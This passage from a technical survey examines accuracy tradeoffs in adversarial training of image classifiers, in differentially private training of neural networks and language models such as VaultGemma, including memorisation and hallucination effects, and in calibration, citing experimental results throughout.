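The usual search, projected gradient descent, starts from a random change within the cap. Each round computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's loss, shifts the value a little in that direction, and pulls it back if it has passed the cap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten rounds with shifts of 2 colour steps under the 8-step cap. A colour value of 100 can end up anywhere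 from 92 to 108, and ten rounds are enough to move it across that whole range. Training with this search takes about nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training.

The search can miss the worst change, so RobustBench tests models with a stronger set of four attacks, called AutoAttack.

### Why extra examples can hurt

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained networks on increasingly large portions of CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. The gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank as the number of labelled images grew. They concluded that the tradeoff might disappear with unlimited data.

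Adversarial training, surprisingly, lowers clean accuracy even though it only adds correctly labelled examples. Raghunathan and colleagues explain this with linear regression. Suppose a learner must predict a quantity that always equals the first of three features, and picks the smallest coefficients that fit its data. Its only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and value 0, so it sets every coefficient to zero. Now add a second, correctly labelled example with features (1, 1, 0) and value 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the learner now relies partly on the irrelevant second feature. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 9) = 2.5.

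A third example, with features (0, 1, 0) and value 0, would determine all the coefficients correctly and reduce the error to zero. The harm therefore comes from having too few examples to determine the model and filling the gaps with a rule that doesn't suit the data. The altered images in adversarial training correspond to the second example.

Robust self-training supplements the labelled data with unlabelled images. A developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large collection of new images, and then runs adversarial training on the old and new images together. Training on these labels keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its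 clean error.

They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. All four networks below have the same architecture, and the attack used 20 rounds of search under the 8-step cap.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

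The unlabelled images raised both accuracies of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower than the ordinary network's. Without the extra images, the gap was 7.9 points.

The loss of clean accuracy from robust training also depends on what the adversary may do, and there was no loss when the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size. Against this adversary, ordinary training gave 94.6% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these to 95.0% and 73.9%, and robust self-training raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

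### Small but useful details

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that the need for extra data can be extreme. As in Nakkiran's example, a string of bits determines the label, and one extra number, here a tiny one, also reveals it until an adversary erases that number. A robust learner is now limited by data instead of computation, because the rule that links the bits to the label is arbitrary. A perfect robust classifier exists, but with just 22 bits, which have 4.2 million possible combinations, learning it takes millions of examples. A training set of 50,000 examples reveals the labels of at most 1.2% of the combinations. A robust learner can only guess the others, which keeps its robust accuracy below 51% on average over the possible rules.

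Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They ranked the 3,072 directions in which images differ by how much variance each holds, then removed the top 512. Only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network trained on what was left classified about 85% of test images correctly. The top 16 directions held about 72% of the variance but gave only about 43% test accuracy. When they combined these 16 with everything after the top 512, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one only 35%. Photographs therefore contain faint details that help an ordinary classifier and that an adversary can easily overwrite, like the weak features in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues.

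Prach and Lampert measured the effect of more data on networks whose output can't change by more than their input does. This property makes it possible to certify robustness, meaning to prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's answer. They limited the total size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance, rather than the change to each colour value. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, whereas extra computation on the same data helped much less. The architecture was not the obstacle, since one they built reached either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss, though they could not get both at once.

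These experiments show that the shortage of data matters, but they don't show that unlimited data would close the accuracy gap entirely. If some faint details carry information that appears nowhere else in the image, a robust classifier must do without it, however many examples it is trained on. A gap that shrinks over the available range of data could still end at either zero or a few points.

### Scaling up

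Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. Image generators let them go well beyond the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

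According to the fitted formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same budget, beat its robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The best new network, trained with a larger budget, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 71.07%, and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, which come from one family of networks and one training recipe, so better methods could change both figures.

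### Attacked images that people misread

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions. The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

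An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Most of these no longer showed any clear object, but in 39% of them, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the raters.

Robust accuracy requires the original label to stay right for every image within the cap. The 8-step rule was meant to permit only changes that don't matter to a person, but it fails to do so for about 7% of the test images. A classifier that gives such an image the label people would give it is marked wrong. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. About 6 points of the network's apparent shortfall therefore come from the definition of a small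 change, and redefining it would remove them. The other 20 points are real errors on images that people can still recognise.

Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, not the people, who might do worse against changes designed to fool them. But the study weakens the argument by Nakkiran and by Raghunathan and colleagues that human vision proves a fully accurate and robust classifier is possible, because people aren't fully robust under the 8-step rule either. Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that the attacks used in training create invalid images. Training a network to keep the old label on such images could also reduce its clean accuracy somewhat.

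### Visible changes and human categories

The definition of a small change could instead include any change that leaves a picture recognisable. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes such as coloured geometric patterns, added objects, blur and artistic styles. The share of correctly classified images that these changes caused models to misclassify fell by 3.2 percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. On the fitted line, this share falls only from about 36% to 23% across the whole range of dataset sizes. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these figures don't separate the two effects.

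This kind of robustness improves as vision models improve, without adversarial training. It is weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because the image changes were fixed in advance and not tailored to each model. An ordinary network can classify blurred images accurately and still have almost no robust accuracy under the 8-step rule.

Adversarial training doesn't make a network categorize images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree. One might confidently label a picture a lion, for example, while the other labeled it a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On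 the pictures designed to split it from another classifier, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because each choice a person made agreed with exactly one classifier of a pair. A classifier that saw as people do would still have scored far above the others, but none did. The 50% constraint doesn't apply to seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones.

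Reznik and colleagues point out that this is not a failure of robustness as researchers define it, because adversarial training constrains a model's answers only very close to natural photographs, and the generated pictures were further away. But the result does mean that higher scores under the 8-step rule, or the 4-step rule usual for ImageNet, are not evidence of progress towards human vision.

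### Which ordinary model to compare with

Robustness papers usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which doesn't show how much accuracy is lost relative to ordinary models. Bunzel's comparison of 186 robust models with ordinary ones gives this loss for four tests. The last column below includes only models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture. The column before it also includes models that Bunzel matched to a related architecture as a proxy.

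| Test | Robust models | Points below best ordinary model | Points below same or similar architecture | Points below same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture removes between a third and just over half of the apparent loss in accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model reaches 91.0% accuracy and the median ordinary model on the public leaderboard reaches 82.6%, so the average robust model trails them by 17.88 and 9.48 percentage points, respectively.

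The proxies make up 94 of the 184 matches. They change the average little on CIFAR-10 but raise it by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, and part of that increase looks like a mistake. Bunzel gives a gap of 20.21 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the proxy architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary network of the same family, gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The CIFAR-100 average of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. Without the proxies the average is 13.96 points, but it rests on only ten models.

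Bunzel reports two robust models that are slightly more accurate than their matched baselines. The first leads by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with a limit on total change, but its baseline is a proxy. The most robust model in the same test leads by 0.17 points, also against a proxy. All nine models in that test with an exact match trail their baselines, by at least 0.84 points. The second of the two models leads by 0.39 points on ImageNet against an exact match. However, for many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe although an improved one was available, so a lead this small might disappear against a better-trained ordinary network.

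Another bias makes the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, but the ordinary networks of the same architecture used as their baselines generally did not. In the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, extra images raised the ordinary network's accuracy too, from 95.2% to 96.4%.

### Data, methods and the narrowing gap

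Bunzel's figures by year of publication show how far the average robust model was behind the best ordinary model of its time.

| Year | Gap on CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Gap on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 11.1 | no models |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 13.7 |

The leaderboard suggests that developers did not narrow the gap by settling for less robustness. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ten most robust models are also more accurate than the average robust model.

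New training methods alone explain little of the improvement. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used smaller attacks on training images already close to the decision boundary, after finding that this hardly affected robustness and could help clean accuracy. With a WideResNet-28-10 network and no extra images, their method reached 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for standard adversarial training. A variant gained another 0.34 points of robust accuracy but lost 4.74 points of clean accuracy, so developers still face a steep tradeoff when the data and network are fixed. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used far more images, parameters and computation, scored 6 points higher than the main method on clean images and 22 points higher on attacked ones.

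Another way to limit the damage is to start with a good ordinary network and change as little of it as possible. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that 5% of a network's parameters received about two-thirds of the adjustment signal during adversarial training. Updating only about 5% of the parameters gave robust accuracy close to, and sometimes above, that of full adversarial training. The paper still describes the tradeoff as persistent.

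Scale has also helped on ImageNet. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating earlier robust accuracy records by 11.4 points with a very large network and a web-scale dataset. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented in 2025, reports 71.54% with synthetic images and larger models.

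Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and uses an image generator to clean each picture first. The generator adds noise to drown out the adversary's change, then removes the noise. *NADD* (2026) reports record clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet for one such method, and observes that adversarially trained models generally have lower clean accuracy than models protected by cleaning. But *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which describes another cleaning method, warns that AutoAttack is a weaker test of these defences than an attack that averages over their random noise. AutoAttack may therefore overstate their robust accuracy.

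Some apparent gains in robustness disappear under a stronger attack. The most robust CIFAR-100 model in Bunzel's comparison adds an operation to an existing robust network. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.09 points. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists a stronger attack that reduces the modified network's robust accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original's 42.66%, so the modification has no advantage on either measure.

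On CIFAR-10, robust networks now nearly match the clean accuracy of ordinary networks of similar design. The adversarially trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues was 7.9 points behind its ordinary counterpart, while the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.7 points behind the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for a similar but slightly shallower ordinary network. That ordinary network was trained without the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used for the robust one, so the gap at equal resources is probably larger. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, which is 5.8 points ahead of the same robust network. The ten most robust models in Bunzel's comparison are still about 13 points behind the best ordinary model on ImageNet and about 21 points behind on CIFAR-100. The gap has shrunk wherever researchers have added data and computation, but they have not yet shown that it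 falls to zero.

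## Experiments on training with differential privacy

In theory, differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when a convex model has plenty of data for its number of parameters, and more when rare examples matter. The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a private neural network must lose, so researchers have had to find out by training such networks. Their early results greatly overstated the loss.

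### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each step computes a gradient for each example in a random batch. An example's gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise its loss fastest, so the parameters are moved a little in the direction opposite to the average gradient. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) changed this procedure to limit how much any one example can contribute.

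DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a cap C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. No example can then move the sum of the gradients by more than C. Next, the algorithm adds random noise to the sum, enough to hide any single contribution. For a batch of B examples with gradients g,

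noisy average gradient = [ Σ g · min(1, C/|g|) + σC · z ] / B

where z is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise. Finally, a procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy spent at each step, and training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Some of the apparent tradeoff between privacy and accuracy came from loose proofs. Suppose each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training takes 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem guaranteed ε = 9.34 for this run, while the accountant that Abadi and colleagues invented guarantees ε = 1.26. Leaving δ aside, the proven limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output falls from a factor of about 11,000 to 3.5 for the same model.

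### Why large batches help

The noise in the average gradient has a typical size of σC/B for each parameter, so with σ and C fixed, it is 16 times smaller for a batch of 4,096 than for a batch of 256. But a larger batch also uses each record more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

With small batches, the dilution wins. However rarely a record comes up, σ can't fall far below 1, because too little noise would expose the record in the steps that do use it. Enlarging the batch spreads this nearly fixed amount of noise over more examples. Once batches are large, σ has to rise in proportion to B, and the gain stops. It follows from the theorem by Abadi and colleagues that the noise in the average gradient is then, up to a constant,

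C · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (εN)

for T steps and N records. From there, a developer can reduce the noise only with more records, fewer steps or weaker privacy.

### Tuning, scale and public data

On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10 they reached 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2, compared with about 80% for the same network without privacy. The first layers of these CIFAR-10 networks came from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the researchers treated as public data.

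Progress was slow, and by early 2022 the best private network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached 71.7% accuracy at ε = 7.5. Many researchers believed large networks were unsuited to DP-SGD because the norm of the added noise grows with the number of parameters, so they turned to small networks or hand-designed image features.

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that a standard 40-layer network could do better. Their first version had 50.8% accuracy at ε = 8 on images held back for validation. They then made five changes in turn:

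- a layer that keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale without mixing information between images (66.3%)
- batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 (70.0%)
- rescaled weights (71.2%)
- gradients averaged over 16 cropped or flipped copies of each image (78.4%)
- parameters averaged over many steps (79.7%)

The copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee because their gradients are averaged before clipping, so each image still contributes at most C. With even larger batches and 32 copies, test accuracy reached 81.4%. Every version had the same guarantee, so about 29 points of the original loss were due to the training method rather than privacy. Without privacy, the same kind of network exceeds 95%, about 14 points higher. The stated ε also omits the privacy lost in choosing the settings, which De and colleagues tuned on the same dataset.

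Pretraining on public data closed most of the remaining gap. The developer first trains a network on the public data in the ordinary way, then fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD.

| Private data | Public pretraining data | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | none | not reported | 32.4% |
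| ImageNet | 4 billion images held by Google | 84.4% | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning the last of these networks without privacy gave 88.5%, so privacy cost it only 1.8 points at ε = 8.

### The dispute over public pretraining

In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object that such models are less private than they sound, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data, often text or images collected from the web, has no protection, and a model can memorise it. They give the example of Peter W., a real person who had once posted his phone number alongside technical documents. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could complete the number. A company that fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 could truthfully call the fine-tuning private, but its model might still give out Peter W.'s number.

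Pretraining data can include text that people never chose to publish. GPT-2's, for instance, included the log of an online chat about politics whose participants probably didn't know it was public. Tramèr and colleagues worry that leaks from models sold as "privacy-preserving" would damage trust in differential privacy elsewhere, such as in the census. Pretraining on curated data, or with people's consent, would avoid this problem, but they leave open whether it would work as well. They also point out that the best pretrained models were too large to run on people's own devices, so users would have to send their private data to a remote service.

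Another objection is that all ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text from the web, classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any CIFAR-10 training images, which amounts to ε = 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem that nobody can learn anything from private data at ε = 0, because CLIP learned from other data. Public pretraining removes much of the tradeoff by narrowing the set of records that the guarantee has to cover. The case for doing so is weak if the public records are sensitive, and the gain may be small if they don't resemble the private ones.

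Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested the second possibility on medical images. One dataset has about 35,000 training photographs of retinas, labelled by the severity of diabetic eye disease. The scores below are for one network design and use AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

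| Start of training | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining on everyday photographs helped at every level of privacy, so public data can be useful even when they look quite different from the private data. But pretraining didn't always reduce the loss from privacy. It cut the loss from 4.3 points to 2.8 at ε = 8, but raised it from 6.5 to 14.3 at ε = 1, because the pretrained network had more to gain from fine-tuning and strong privacy blocked much of that gain. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, a linear classifier using hand-designed features and no public data did better than linear classifiers built on pretrained networks. The changes De and colleagues had made for CIFAR-10 also gave inconsistent results on the medical images.

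Choosing better public data can improve private training. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) used part of the private data to learn how much weight to give each public dataset, and the rest for fine-tuning. No record was used in both stages, so the total privacy loss was no greater than the larger of the two stages' losses. On one collection of chest X-rays, this raised the average AUC by up to 3.7 points over the usual equal weighting and other baselines. The public datasets were two other collections of chest X-rays, and the method did not protect the privacy of their patients. Mokhtari and colleagues had treated one of these collections as private.

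### Scaling laws for private language models

Language models need far more data than image classifiers, and much of it may be personal. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) privately trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from scratch. They used models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They estimated the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, the noise in the average gradient. For any dataset size and ε, these estimates show how best to divide a given amount of computation between a larger model, larger batches and more steps.

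For the same amount of computation, the best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. The usual advice is to train ordinary models on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For private models with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, because computation is better used for large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, than for larger models.

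Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations. This fits the formula for large batches, in which the noise depends on the number of records and ε but not on the batch size. The performance lost to privacy here depends on the available resources, and data is the scarce one. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, a generous ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. This estimate is an extrapolation, because they ran all their experiments with batches of 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger ones.

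### VaultGemma

Google then used these laws to plan a much larger training run. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, an openly released model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since the guarantee covers the pretraining text, the main objection of Tramèr and colleagues does not apply.

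Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. This is about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or more than 50,000 per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the scaling laws hold for models larger than the small ones used to derive them.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending of a short text) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
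| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That estimate is fair on average, but the results vary by benchmark. VaultGemma scored nearly 9 points below GPT-2, a 2019 model, on HellaSwag and 5 points above it on TriviaQA. Compared with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, its largest deficit was on TriviaQA, which tests specific facts. We would expect this from the long-tail argument, since many facts appear in few training records.

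VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B differ in more than privacy, however. VaultGemma used the training data and recipe of the previous generation, Gemma 2, and its developers shortened the training sequences to allow large batches. Some of the 22-point gap on HellaSwag may therefore come from differences in design and data between the two generations. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. Isolating the effect of privacy would require comparing VaultGemma with a model trained by the same recipe without clipping and noise, or with the best ordinary model that the same amount of computation could produce. These two comparisons would measure slightly different things.

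VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. A Google talk in June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), presented it as proof that the method works at production scale, but focused on private fine-tuning of existing models. Private fine-tuning takes less compute, but its privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

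### False statements from private models

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) reports experiments on what a privately trained model writes when it lacks a fact, which benchmark scores don't show. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI or science topics that were newer than the model's original training data. They then asked the model to write articles on those 355 topics. Another language model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The share of claims that pass is called FactScore.

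| Model | FactScore, AI topics | FactScore, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4 to 5 points, and private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. The private models mainly failed to learn the new material. They did not clearly become less truthful than the model they started from, and their accuracy on articles from the original training data hardly changed. The differences from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except on the AI topics at ε = 16 when results were averaged by topic.

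Five graduate students who checked claims from 30 of the AI articles found a larger effect in one respect. Among the articles on which both models had scored at least 50%, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about which claims had support, so the scores in the table are only a rough guide.

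Perplexity, a common measure of private language models, would not have shown the loss of factual accuracy. It measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. On science topics, the model trained with differential privacy at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but got fewer facts right.

VaultGemma also made more false statements than ordinary models. Its FactScore on the AI topics was 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B. On science topics, it scored 39.5%, while the other two scored just over 50%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, although it is older than all the science articles in the test.

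Ramesh and colleagues trace part of the effect to flatter output distributions. In the private models, 90% of the probability was spread over more candidates for the next token, including wrong answers. Miao and Kearns had reduced hallucination by repeating some training examples, which concentrates probability on known facts. Privacy noise has the opposite effect. In a small simulation with made-up facts, Ramesh and colleagues found that hallucination rose steadily as they added noise to the model's counts.

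One experiment tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. Researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With privacy at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned no facts, even at that frequency. The facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, so these thresholds may not apply to training on web data. VaultGemma answered 11% of trivia questions correctly at ε = 2, so it must have learned some facts that appear many times in its enormous training set.

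A model trained with differential privacy, like an ordinary one, could abstain when it lacks a fact. Ramesh and colleagues did not test training for abstention, but they expect it could reduce the tradeoff without removing it.

### Repeated text and the choice of record

Before releasing VaultGemma, Google tested whether the model had memorised its training text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million training passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They detected no exact or close copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

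*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 audit by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, used harder cases. It tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and that a model could not complete just by repeating a simple pattern. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, the rates were 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. Private training thus seems to have reduced the copying of repeated text by only about 30%. Gemma 2 2B may have copied more partly because larger models memorise more, but Llama 3.2 1B is about as large as VaultGemma.

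The audit is consistent with the guarantee, which compares a model trained with one sequence to a model trained without it. If a passage appears in five sequences, a model trained without one of them can still learn it from the other four. The guarantee for all five together is much weaker, because the limits for single records multiply. At ε = 2, ignoring δ, the probability of an output can change by a factor of at most 7.4 for one copy and about 22,000 for five. The second limit is too loose to rule out much, although it doesn't mean the model will reproduce the passage. Google's sampling also repeated some documents up to seven times in the training mixture and counted each copy as a separate record, so even a text that exists only once on the web could have a total ε of 14.

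Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. This is often what a developer wants, since widely repeated facts are mostly public knowledge. But it does not protect people whose private details appear on many pages, such as someone whose leaked address has spread across the web.

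Developers can protect such people by choosing a larger record. If all copies of a document count as one record, the guarantee covers repeated documents too. If everything a person wrote counts as one record, it covers the whole person. But larger records mean fewer of them. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences. If each person had written 100 of those sequences, counting each person as one record would leave only 130 million records. By the formula for large batches, the noise in the average gradient would then be 100 times as large at the same ε. Keeping the sequence as the record would avoid the extra noise, but each person's total ε could reach 200, which is too high for useful protection.

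An ε of 2 can therefore mean very different levels of protection and losses of accuracy. Chen and colleagues used the stricter kind of protection, treating all of one person's emails as a single record, when they trained a model on the emails of employees of Enron, an American energy company. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is the better choice when a developer knows which data belong to whom. Web text seldom includes that information, so Google chose a unit it could count.

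## Experiments on calibration across generations of models

For any task, some model is both perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, so a conflict between these goals can only come from how people train or use models. But researchers have twice found that more accurate models were worse calibrated, first among image classifiers and then among language models.

### Accurate but overconfident image classifiers

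In 2005, researchers reported that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the 5-layer network's was close to its accuracy.

They measured the problem with expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 100% confident in every answer but right only 73% of the time has an ECE of 0.27.

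Deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. Guo and colleagues suggested a cause, though they did not claim to have proved it. The usual training loss is −ln(probability given to the right label). Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network is right on all its training images and on 73% of test images. If its confidence rises from 90% to 99% on every image, the training loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01. On test images, accuracy stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.70 to 1.25 and the ECE from 0.17 to 0.26.

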